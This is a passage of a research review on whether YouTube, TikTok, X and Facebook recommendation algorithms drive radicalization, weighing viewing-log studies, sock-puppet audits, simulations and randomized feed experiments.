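Records of what YouTube recommended, alongside what people watched, are helpful but do not show whether the recommendations or the viewers' own tastes led them to extremist videos. YouTube bases its recommendations on what a person has watched, so someone who wants extremist videos will be recommended more of them. Earlier recommendations may also have partly shaped what that person wants. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the recommendations without changing the person's tastes, as they try to do with automated accounts and in experiments on real viewers.

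### Supply and demand

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, object that academics took the "narrative" of a radicalization pipeline from journalists. They propose that YouTube made it cheap to supply political videos that some people already wanted. One person with a webcam can make an hour of video in an hour, and donations from a few devoted fans can pay the rent. They suggest that the audience included men who distrusted the mainstream media and had little work and few friends. In their account, recommendations helped these viewers and creators find each other but did not create the demand.

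Munger and Phillips rely mainly on view counts for 35 right-wing channels between 2013 and 2018. Views of Alt-right and Alt-lite videos rose until the middle of 2017 and then fell steeply, even though their creators were uploading more. Mainstream conservative channels grew or held steady. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had settled for the extremists because nothing closer to their own views was available, and left when such videos appeared.

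The audience for the most extreme channels began to fall in 2017, but it should have kept growing if YouTube's recommendations steadily pushed people toward extremes. YouTube's decision to demote such videos cannot explain the fall, because the company did not announce it until January 2019.

But an unannounced change might explain the fall. YouTube (2019) said in the same announcement that it had made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in the previous year alone. The fall is also less clear in the larger set of 84 Alt-right channels that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied. Videos from 2017 had about 108 million views and videos from 2018 had about 106 million, although the newer videos had had less time to collect views. The number of comments more than doubled.

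Munger and Phillips present their account as a hypothesis that fits the trends. They also treat demand as something viewers bring to YouTube, but Cain's taste for far-right videos seems to have developed while he watched. Recommendations in 2015 could have helped create the demand in 2017.

### What 300,000 Americans watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of actual viewing. It used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, so most of its data predate YouTube's change. It measured extremity by channel, and its far-right category included white supremacists and promoters of conspiracy theories such as QAnon.

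Far-right videos made up 0.17 percent of viewing time in 2016 and 0.30 percent in 2019. The number of people who watched mainly far-right news channels peaked at the end of 2016 and then declined slightly, so the growth came from heavier viewing rather than a larger core audience. The researchers estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched at least some far-right content in an average month.

If recommendations were drawing people to the far right, far-right channels should get a larger share of their views from other YouTube videos than news channels usually do. About 36 percent of far-right views came directly after another YouTube video, compared with 40 percent for mainstream left-leaning channels. Another 41 percent of far-right views came from outside websites. A further 8 percent came from YouTube's homepage, which also shows recommendations, so up to 44 percent of far-right views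 could have followed a recommendation. The comparison with ordinary news is more informative than either total, and it gives no sign that YouTube was favoring the far right.

They also found that far-right videos did not become more common as a session went on, even in sessions of 20 videos or more. Four fifths of all sessions consisted of a single video. The finding is good evidence against the idea that YouTube routinely leads people from campaign rally videos to Holocaust denial in one evening, but it is much weaker evidence about a change like Cain's, which took years.

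Regular viewers of far-right channels were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that these viewers were following their own preferences, but some of them may have learned about those websites on YouTube.

The records also show how viewers moved between groups from month to month. The researchers use "anti-woke" for channels that define themselves by their opposition to progressive movements, including most of the Intellectual Dark Web. In an average month, 2 percent of the people who mainly watched these channels switched to mainly watching the far right, while 6 percent of the far-right group went the other way. Over a year, about a fifth of the anti-woke audience would spend time in the far-right group if different people switched every month, but hardly any would if the same few kept switching back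 and forth.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not see which recommendations people ignored. They also lacked detailed data from phones, where about twice as many people used YouTube as on computers. They acknowledge that none of their tests can rule out the recommender as a cause, but the tests make a large effect on the average American viewer unlikely.

### What the 2019 change rules out

In January 2019 YouTube said it would begin recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. By June, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), U.S. views of these videos from recommendations had fallen by more than half. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported that the company had made more than 30 changes and that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they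 did not subscribe to. The 70 percent figure compares four weeks in September and October with the time in January when the changes began.

YouTube published these numbers as a success, but they are also evidence about the older system. If viewing of this kind fell by 70 percent, recommendations had previously delivered more than three times as much of it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they made no difference to what people saw.

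The company gave no figure in hours, and borderline content includes misinformation unrelated to the far right. YouTube also banned white supremacist videos in June 2019, so the new recommendations may not have caused all of the change. People who were no longer recommended the videos may have found some of them in other ways.

The best data on what YouTube recommended to real people come from after the change. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. The study ran from July to December 2020 and used experts' lists of 290 extremist channels and 322 "alternative" ones, a milder category that included Joe Rogan's.

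Only 6 percent of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 15 percent watched an alternative one. About 85 percent of extremist views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. In a survey two years earlier, the viewers had tended to score high on hostility toward women and resentment of Black Americans.

Chen and colleagues then looked for "rabbit holes", which they defined by adding one condition at a time.

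| Condition added | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One percent of participants reached an extremist channel in this way. The study is strong evidence that this was uncommon on desktop computers in the United States in late 2020.

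The 2020 data collected by Chen and colleagues do not show that recommendations rarely led people to extremist channels in 2016. Someone who subscribed to a white nationalist in 2016 because of a recommendation would count in 2020 as an already committed viewer. The survey of resentment dates from late 2018, so earlier viewing could have influenced those answers too. If the old recommendation system had already reached everyone who was susceptible, Chen and colleagues would have found much the same thing. They acknowledge this and say they cannot judge how YouTube worked before it changed the system.

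Later studies have the same limitation. For example, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, by Reissman and Gardiner, describes a test with automated accounts based on viewing histories from 2021 and 2022. The test supports the title's claim about the algorithm at that time, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm radicalized people in earlier years.

### What survives for 2015–2018

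There is little support for the claim that YouTube was turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists in those years. But its recommendations very probably introduced some people to extremist creators they would not otherwise have watched. Tens of thousands of commenters moved from milder channels to the Alt-right, and viewing of borderline videos from recommendations fell sharply when YouTube changed the system.

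Some evidence also suggests that the software could change what people watched. According to the New York Times, Google's engineers introduced a system called Reinforce to keep people watching longer by expanding their tastes. A Google researcher told a conference that it could "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube replied that the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate. Neither statement concerns extremism in particular, but a system that broadens people's tastes could sometimes broaden them to include extremist videos.

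The largest gap in the evidence is the effect on viewers' beliefs. None of these studies surveyed viewers before and after they watched extremist videos in 2015–2018. Bellingcat, an investigative news site, found that members of far-right chat rooms named YouTube more often than anything else as the cause of their conversion. They may well have been right, but they may not know or remember whether YouTube's algorithm recommended the videos they credit.

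### Creators and audiences

Tracking viewers from one channel to another also misses changes within the channels. Molyneux moved further right while Cain was watching, so a loyal viewer could have ended up watching more extreme videos without switching to a new channel. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) argues that radicalization is best understood as rapid feedback in which creators and audiences radicalize each other.

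Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, tried to find out whether changes in what channels produce lead changes in what viewers watch, or the reverse. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their viewing histories for the year between. They measured extremity with survey questions that bear more directly on violence than a list of channels watched does. For instance, they asked whether people would support an organization that shared their beliefs about abortion even if it sometimes resorted to violence. Among those who had watched enough videos to analyze, 52 had become markedly more extreme and 286 had hardly changed.

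The videos the 52 watched contained 13 percent more language of grievance and about 7 percent more angry language. These differences are modest, and the 52 encountered less angry language at the end of the year than at the beginning, whereas one would expect more if increasingly angry videos were drawing them in. Most of the channels they favored were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox.

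To study the direction of influence, the researchers used Granger tests, which check whether one series of numbers helps predict another. If angry videos on Monday help predict angry viewing on Thursday, beyond what earlier viewing already predicts, production "Granger-causes" consumption. For the more extreme group, production Granger-caused consumption of anger, language about power and references to out-groups. Anger was the only one of the three for which viewing also helped predict what creators made next.

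The result fits Munger's idea of feedback but is weak evidence for it. A war or a court ruling can make creators angry first and viewers a few days later without either group influencing the other. The 52 people cannot have changed what CNN broadcasts, so their viewing could at best represent that of a much larger audience. Chandio and Nithyanand ran 24 of these tests and reported the time lag that gave the strongest result for each. Six were statistically significant. At least one would be expected by chance, and probably more because they chose the lags this way.

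### Harm that an average can hide

Suppose recommendations lead 990 out of 1,000 viewers to watch one minute less of extremist video a week, because they offer music and cooking instead, and lead the other 10 to watch an hour more. The average falls by about 0.4 minutes. Researchers who reported only the average would correctly conclude that recommendations reduce extremist viewing overall, but they would miss the increase among the 10 viewers who are the main concern.

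In Chen and colleagues' panel of 1,181 people, about seven participants (0.6 percent) accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. Their model predicts less than five seconds of extremist video a week for someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism and 51 minutes for someone with the highest. Any effect of recommendations could be concentrated among a few people at the top of that scale, and the panel is too small to measure it there.

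The number of people who would have to be affected depends on the kind of violence. A mob requires a crowd in one place, and a persecution that relies on public support requires a large part of the population. The small audiences in these studies are evidence that YouTube was not producing either in the United States. They do not rule out an effect on mass shootings, because one person can carry out a shooting alone.

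One percent of participants followed a recommendation to an extremist channel, which would be a million people in a country with 100 million viewers. If one in 10,000 of them went on to commit an attack because of what they saw, there would be 100 attackers, or one for every million viewers. A panel of 1,181 people would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including any of them. Even the panel of 309,813 would have only about a 27 percent chance, and the researchers would not know which participant was the attacker.

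Munger and Phillips note that several recent mass shooters cited websites such as YouTube as an influence, but warn that no number of such stories can establish a trend. This is a fair objection to claims about YouTube's audience as a whole, but 100 attackers could kill many people without changing any trend that these studies measured.

To study violence this rare, researchers would have to start with the attackers, as epidemiologists start with patients when a disease is rare. They could compare attackers' viewing histories with those of similar people who never hurt anyone, and check what YouTube had recommended to each person before they first watched an extremist channel. For attacks that followed years of viewing before 2019, they would need YouTube's records of those recommendations, if it kept them.

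## Tests of recommenders with automated accounts and simulated users

Researchers cannot use viewing records to separate a recommender's influence from the viewer's own taste. They can instead replace the viewer with an automated account, also called a sock puppet or bot, that they program to watch videos matching tastes they choose. The account records everything the platform recommends, including videos that a person would have ignored.

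### How an audit works

Researchers call these tests audits. They create accounts, give each one a viewing history, and record what the platform recommends. They then classify the recommendations and compare them with those given to other accounts or with a baseline. For example, they might have one account watch 100 conservative videos and another watch 100 liberal ones, then compare what YouTube shows on each account's homepage.

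The result can depend on choices at every step. A single site can have several sets of recommendations to record. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit run from Kyrgyzstan, collected YouTube's homepage, search results, sidebar and autoplay videos separately. An account that always takes the top suggestion may end up somewhere different from one that picks at random, and 20 clicks may lead further than five. How the account is trained also matters. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that passively watching partisan videos was not enough to make an account's feed noticeably political. If the researchers had stopped there, they might have concluded that TikTok does not personalize political content.

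Scoring the videos may be the most important choice. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, scored each video by its audience on Twitter. They took the people who had tweeted a video and counted how many well-known conservatives (R) and liberals (L) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

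A video with a count of 30 conservatives and 10 liberals has a slant of (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5, on a scale from −1 (very left) to 1 (very right). A CNN video that criticizes Barack Obama can therefore count as right-wing. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, instead gave each video the label of its channel.

Two teams reached opposite conclusions about the political lean of YouTube's recommendations. Haroon and colleagues trained some accounts on centrist videos, and the top homepage recommendation for these accounts was right-wing or very right-wing 44 percent of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues looked at 272 accounts with no history. Only 3 percent of the videos recommended to them were about news or politics, and of those, 42 percent were on the left and 6 percent on the right. The audits differed in their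 dates, their accounts' histories and their political labels, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

### Two YouTube audits that seem to clash

Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 automated YouTube accounts. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers recorded each account's homepage, then had the account start from a randomly chosen video and follow the "up next" suggestion 20 times.

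The homepages tended to be "congenial", the researchers' term for matching the training. The top recommendation was very right-wing for 65.5 percent of the very right accounts and very left-wing for 58 percent of the very left ones. For the very right accounts, very right-wing videos were also 37 percent more common at the end of the trail than at the start, but there was no such increase for the very left accounts.

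The 37 percent increase mostly reflects personalization rather than a gradual slide to the right. According to a 2022 preprint of the study, a fifth of the starting videos came from each category, whatever the account had watched in training. The share of very right-wing videos therefore rose from about 20 percent to about 27 percent. It had already jumped to about 34 percent at the first step, when YouTube recommended videos like those the accounts had watched in training, and it was lower by the end.

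The videos hardly became more extreme along the way. The average slant of the very right-wing videos that very right-wing accounts watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79. The preprint reported a slightly larger shift and described the recommendations as "increasingly radical", but the published article reports no meaningful increase in extremity.

The researchers also checked for 4,150 channels that earlier studies had put in categories such as QAnon, white identitarian and conspiracy. The share of recommendations that went to these channels rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, then declined. About 36 percent of accounts encountered at least one of them. That is almost the same result as a 2 percent share of recommendations, though it sounds much worse. Twenty recommendations with a 2 percent chance each give a 33 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). The list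 was also broad enough to include socialists and religious conservatives.

These results show which videos YouTube would recommend to someone who watched only one kind of political video and then accepted every suggestion. They don't show whether that person would have watched anything milder without the suggestions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) by giving their bots the viewing histories of real people.

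The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three, called counterfactual bots, stopped following the person and relied on recommendations. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

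The quantity that a study sets out to estimate is called its estimand. Here it is a difference between two averages:

preference = slant of what the person watched − slant of what the recommender alone delivered

The table works this out for two invented viewers, with 0 as neutral and higher numbers further to the right.

| | Committed viewer | Casual viewer |
|---|---|---|
| First 60 videos | 0.20 | 0.02 |
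| Next 60, as the person watched them | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Next 60, following recommendations only | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Preference | 0.08 | −0.01 |

The committed viewer's choices were further right than the recommendations, so relying on the recommender would have made this person's viewing more moderate. Relying on it would have made the casual viewer's viewing very slightly more partisan.

Both papers' main findings could come from the same table, because a recommender can give people more of what they like but still less of it than they would have picked for themselves. Haroon and colleagues had no equivalent of the second row, so they would compare 0.12 with 0.03, find that the account with a right-wing history got more right-wing videos, and correctly report that recommendations are congenial. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would compare 0.12 with 0.20 and correctly report that the recommender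 has a moderating influence on committed viewers.

In the real data, the estimated preference was 0.029 against the top sidebar video, 0.016 against a random sidebar video and 0.047 against the homepage. These differences are modest, since the standard deviation of the scores was 0.08. They come from a regression that also adjusted for each person's history. The gap grew by 0.002 or 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60 a person watched, so 30 such videos would add about one standard deviation. For centrist viewers, there was little difference between the bots.

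Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjusted when a viewer's tastes changed. Bots watched the videos in a far-right viewer's history, then switched to those in a moderate viewer's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the bots had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube locks people into their past viewing. But the few remaining videos might draw back a person who was trying to quit, and a test with bots can't detect that effect.

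### What "preference" leaves in

The term "preference" understates the recommender's possible influence. The real people built their histories while YouTube was recommending videos to them, so those histories already include videos they found through recommendations.

Suppose the committed viewer would average 0.05 on a YouTube with no recommendations. With recommendations, the viewer clicks on the most right-wing suggestion every time and averages 0.20, while a bot that picks at random from the same suggestions averages 0.12. The formula gives a preference of 0.08 and makes the recommender appear to have a moderating effect, even though its suggestions raised the viewer's average from 0.05 to 0.20.

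The study has no evidence that this happened, but the possibility means that the researchers have much better evidence about passively following recommendations than about what people would have watched without any. They ran the bots in early 2023, so their results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which might have affected how the software responded.

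### TikTok

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so it is a natural place to look for drift toward extremes. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts on the platform in September 2025 and January 2026. They used a language model to decide, from each video's description and transcript, whether an account with a given interest would watch and like the video or skip it.

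In one part of the audit, 32 accounts each began by finding and watching 25 videos on one polarizing topic. The accounts for each topic were split evenly between its two sides. They then used the feed for about an hour a day over 15 days, watching any video that matched their topic and side. They also watched cooking videos, which served as a neutral interest.

| Topic | Accounts | Videos on the topic in 15 days, all accounts together |
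|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 8 | 6 |
| Vaccines | 8 | 126 |
| Flat earth | 8 | 735 |
| US politics | 8 | 5,117 |

Politics made up 60 to 80 percent of the feed for accounts interested in it. Cooking eventually dominated the feeds of accounts interested in the other three topics. The accounts that had started with anti-vaccine videos were shown an average of about two videos on vaccines in 15 days. If TikTok generally pushed people deeper into misinformation, it should easily have done so with these accounts. But they also watched every cooking video it offered, so it had something else to recommend. Someone who skips everything except anti-vaccine videos might get a very different feed.

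Similarly, *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found that when researchers started from videos about the South China Sea or Taiwan's election, recommendations turned to unrelated entertainment almost at once.

Test accounts that watched partisan US videos were mostly shown content from their own side, but the degree differed by party. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 week-long runs with new accounts in three states, which collected more than 280,000 recommendations. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, largely attacks on Democrats.

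Likes, views and other public measures of popularity did not explain the imbalance, and the researchers could not determine what did. One possible cause is how the accounts were trained, because eight of the 12 Democratic sources were officeholders' accounts, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators. TikTok may have treated the Democratic-trained accounts as fans of politicians and the Republican-trained accounts as fans of influencers, and those groups might get different feeds whatever their party.

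The audit by Pecher and colleagues found the opposite. Four of their accounts watched left-wing and right-wing videos equally, but roughly 85 percent of the partisan videos TikTok sent them were left-wing at first, and 90 percent later. TikTok might have changed its software between the two audits, or different videos might have become popular. In both periods, the feed favored videos hostile to the party holding the White House. Attacks on whoever is in power may be popular on TikTok, but two audits are far too few to establish that.

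A single audit is poor evidence about a platform outside the year it took place. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits after more than three years. They found that watching a video now did the most to personalize a feed, whereas an earlier team had found that following a creator did. Repeating the audits took about nine months of work. The findings could also change completely with the choice of metric.

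### X and its newest-first feed

Audits of X have an advantage because the site offers both a ranked feed ("For You") and a newest-first one ("Following"). Researchers can record both from the same account on the same day and use the newest-first feed as a stated baseline for measuring amplification.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used language models to run 1,120 accounts in the weeks after the 2024 US election. Each account played one of 14 characters with a set age, background and political outlook. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the newest-first feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts.

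Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, using 18 accounts during the 2022 midterms, mostly before the company's new owner changed the site. They too found a shift to the right, but it was small, and the politics of the accounts a user followed had a larger effect than the ranking. The ranked feed also showed right-leaning accounts more posts about false or misleading election rumors. Eighteen accounts are too few for precise estimates, but the two studies' agreement makes some rightward amplification more believable.

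The baseline is imperfect because the ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. A difference between the feeds could come from this larger pool of posts rather than from how X orders them. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare only posts from followed accounts.

### Simulated people

Researchers can also simulate the users and the recommender together. This lets them test designs that no company would try, but the results depend on what they assume about people.

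*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain why bots often encounter extreme content, while records of real viewers suggest that recommendations are little to blame for people's exposure to it. The simulation had 600 users with fixed tastes and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right topics appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offered each user items that similar users had chosen.

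When simulated users picked at random from the recommendations, as many bots do, extreme topics gradually became more common. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent in 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, most ignored the extreme items, and the recommender adjusted to offer fewer. On average, users chose extreme items less often than they would have by picking freely from the whole catalog.

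In the model by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, the same recommender can appear to amplify extreme content when tested with a bot, yet reduce extreme viewing among people. They fairly compare the model to an "existence proof", since it shows that the findings from bots and from people can both be true, but not that YouTube works this way. The simulated users' tastes also never change, so the model cannot test whether recommendations create a taste for extremism.

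*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) simulates people whose opinions can change. Each person has an opinion between −1 and 1 and hears from both neighbors and an online feed. Radicalization here means only that opinions move toward −1 or 1; the model does not include violence. Araújo compared a feed that ignores opinions, one that favors similar opinions, and one that favors controversy by showing people opinions at a certain distance from their own.

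If people only ever move toward opinions they hear, the model gives the familiar result. A feed that favors similar opinions preserves echo chambers, and one that ignores opinions helps to break them up. Araújo then added repulsion, the assumption that hearing a very different opinion pushes people further away from it. Once two opposing camps have formed, they move apart at this speed:

speed = constant × share of the feed from the other camp × distance from the center

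With Araújo's settings and the camps at −0.5 and 0.5, half of the posts a user sees come from the other camp if the feed ignores opinions, but only about 2 percent do if it favors similar opinions. The camps therefore separate nearly 30 times as fast with the feed that ignores opinions.

| Feed | Posts from the other camp, with camps at −0.5 and 0.5 | Average distance from the center at the end |
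|---|---|---|
| Ignores opinions | 50% | 1.00 |
| Favors controversy | More than 99% | 0.95 |
| Favors similar opinions | 2% | 0.79 |

The controversial feed drives people apart fastest at first, then slows because the camps move further apart than the distance it favors. The echo chamber, which divided people most under the first assumption, radicalizes them most slowly under this one.

Researchers dispute the assumption that reverses the ranking. In one field experiment, Republicans who saw liberal posts for a month became more conservative, but laboratory studies have found little sign of such repulsion. The model shows that it is worth measuring how often people react this way, and to what. Until researchers know this, a company cannot use the model to decide which feed is safer.

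A simulation with fixed assumptions can support different conclusions, depending on how its results are compared. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated people who relied on recommendations to different degrees. At the end of the simulation, those who relied on them more could appear to have more varied consumption. But each person's consumption became less varied over time, however much they relied on recommendations. A researcher who compared only the final results could have reported that recommendations broaden people's tastes.

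### The limits of an automated account

Audits with automated accounts can test whether a system exposes people to certain content, but not whether that content makes them angry, changes their votes or leads them to join a mob. Haroon and colleagues and both teams led by Ibrahim measured recommendations, not attitudes.

The accounts' choices are only as realistic as their instructions. A language model can react to each video more flexibly than a fixed script, but when told to act as a conservative retiree, it may still play a stereotype. Morosini and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving several accounts the same character and changing only the age, gender or location that X could see. Any difference between those accounts must then come from X or from chance, even if the character is unrealistic. They found almost no overall effect of these details. For particular characters,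 they found about twice as many statistically significant effects as chance would produce, so perhaps half of those effects were real.

Platforms may also treat bots differently from people. Mosnar and colleagues requested the data TikTok held on their accounts and found that its software might have ignored some of their likes and follows. TikTok stepped up its bot detection after the 2024 election, which ended the audit by Ibrahim, Jang and their colleagues. If a company shows suspicious accounts a blander feed, an audit could make its system look safer than it is. New accounts are also a poor guide to old ones, because a platform has far more data on someone who has used it for ten years.

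Most of the accusations in this report concern systems that no longer exist. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that recreating YouTube as it was before 2019 is, to their knowledge, impossible. The same is true of Facebook in Myanmar in 2017. Even with the old code, an auditor would need the posts and user behavior from that time to reproduce what people saw.

Audits can provide evidence about the past if someone runs them at the time and keeps the results. Haroon and colleagues built a website to publish daily YouTube recommendations for left-wing, moderate and right-wing accounts. If someone had started a similar archive for Facebook in Burmese in 2013, it could have shown whether Facebook was recommending the pages that Myanmar's military ran disguised as entertainment to new users, and when it began. The archive would have given investigators a dated record of the recommendations, which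 they never had, but it would not have shown who read the pages or what those readers did next.

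## Randomized experiments on real users' feeds

Researchers can use automated accounts to record what a platform recommends, but not to measure how the recommendations affect people. To measure those effects, they can randomly assign real users to different feeds and compare the groups afterward. The groups initially differ only by chance, and these differences shrink as the groups get larger, so confounding is no longer a serious problem. But the result applies only to the feeds compared, and researchers have nearly always measured views, time spent and survey answers rather than violence.

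### Twitter's holdout

When Twitter began ranking its main feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1 percent of users on the old newest-first version. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this holdout, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They defined amplification as a ratio:

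amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts / share of holdout users who saw them) − 1

If 5 percent of people with the ranked feed saw a politician's posts and 2 percent of the holdout did, the amplification is 5/2 − 1, or 150 percent. An amplification of zero means that ranking did not change the posts' reach.

The researchers studied posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the countries, it increased the reach of the largest mainstream party on the right more than that of its counterpart on the left. In Canada, for example, reach rose by 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to what critics of engagement ranking would expect. But elected politicians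 produce a small and fairly respectable share of political speech, so this is weak evidence about anonymous accounts that spread hatred.

Individual politicians on the right gained no more than individual politicians on the left. Both results can be true, because a party's reach counts each reader only once. Suppose two members of a party each reach 10 people in the holdout and 20 in an equally large group with the ranked feed, so each has an amplification of 100 percent. If they share the same 10 readers in the holdout but have different readers in the other group, the party reaches 10 people in the holdout and 40 in the other group, an amplification of 300 percent. If they instead have different readers in the holdout but share the same 20 in the other group, the party reaches 20 people in both groups and its amplification is zero.

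The holdout was also not fully isolated from the ranking algorithm, because its members saw posts that other users had found through the ranked feed and retweeted. This made the two groups' experiences more alike, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. They did not study whether this exposure changed what users believed.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

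In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing people's feeds changed their beliefs. Working with Meta, they moved a random sample of consenting American Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months around the 2020 election. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. At the end of the study, the researchers detected no difference between the groups in political opinions or hostility toward the other party.

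Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes other experiments from the same collaboration, which removed reshared posts from people's feeds or reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources. These changes had no detectable effect on attitudes either. Removing reshared posts is more drastic than cutting the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5, so this is good evidence that reshares had little effect on American users' opinions over a few months. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a similar result from removing political ads for six weeks.

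In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object that the ranked feed in the main experiment was not Facebook's usual one. Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after the election.

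This could account for a large part of the difference in exposure. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed, or about 59 such posts for every 100 in the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes lowered that number by 24 percent throughout the study, it would have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78, without them, and the gap would have been 22 percent instead of 41. This correction is rough because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, but the ranked feed would still have shown people less of this content.

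Guess and colleagues measured the feed that people had at the time, and they acknowledged in the original article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But their estimate is a poor guide to Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month, and others have applied it more broadly. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) call it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. Bagchi and colleagues cite that article as an example of how others interpreted the experiment.

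The emergency changes do not obviously explain why attitudes stayed the same, since they probably made the two feeds differ more than usual in untrustworthy content. But they may also have removed some of the most inflammatory posts from the ranked feed, in which case the experiment could have missed an effect those posts normally have.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

A newest-first feed changes many things at once. It can contain more falsehoods and fewer insults, and the effects of these changes may cancel out. Later researchers looked more closely at hostile posts.

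For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten posts in each of 806 Twitter users' ranked feeds in February 2023, along with the ten newest posts from accounts each user followed. Each person then answered questions about both sets in random order. Ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward political opponents. They also made people feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves someone in the middle of a group past about 8 percent of its members. This is good evidence that Twitter's ranking amplified hostility, but people reported their reactions immediately after reading each post, and those reactions may not have lasted.

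Users said they wanted the political posts in the ranked feed less than those in the newest-first feed. Milli and colleagues therefore simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted. This feed contained less hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. If the same applies to ethnic groups, ranking feeds this way would do little to protect an unpopular minority.

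Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to rearrange X's feed as it loaded, without the company's help. A language model identified posts with several signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence. These made up about 11 percent of what participants normally saw. The 1,256 American participants used their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

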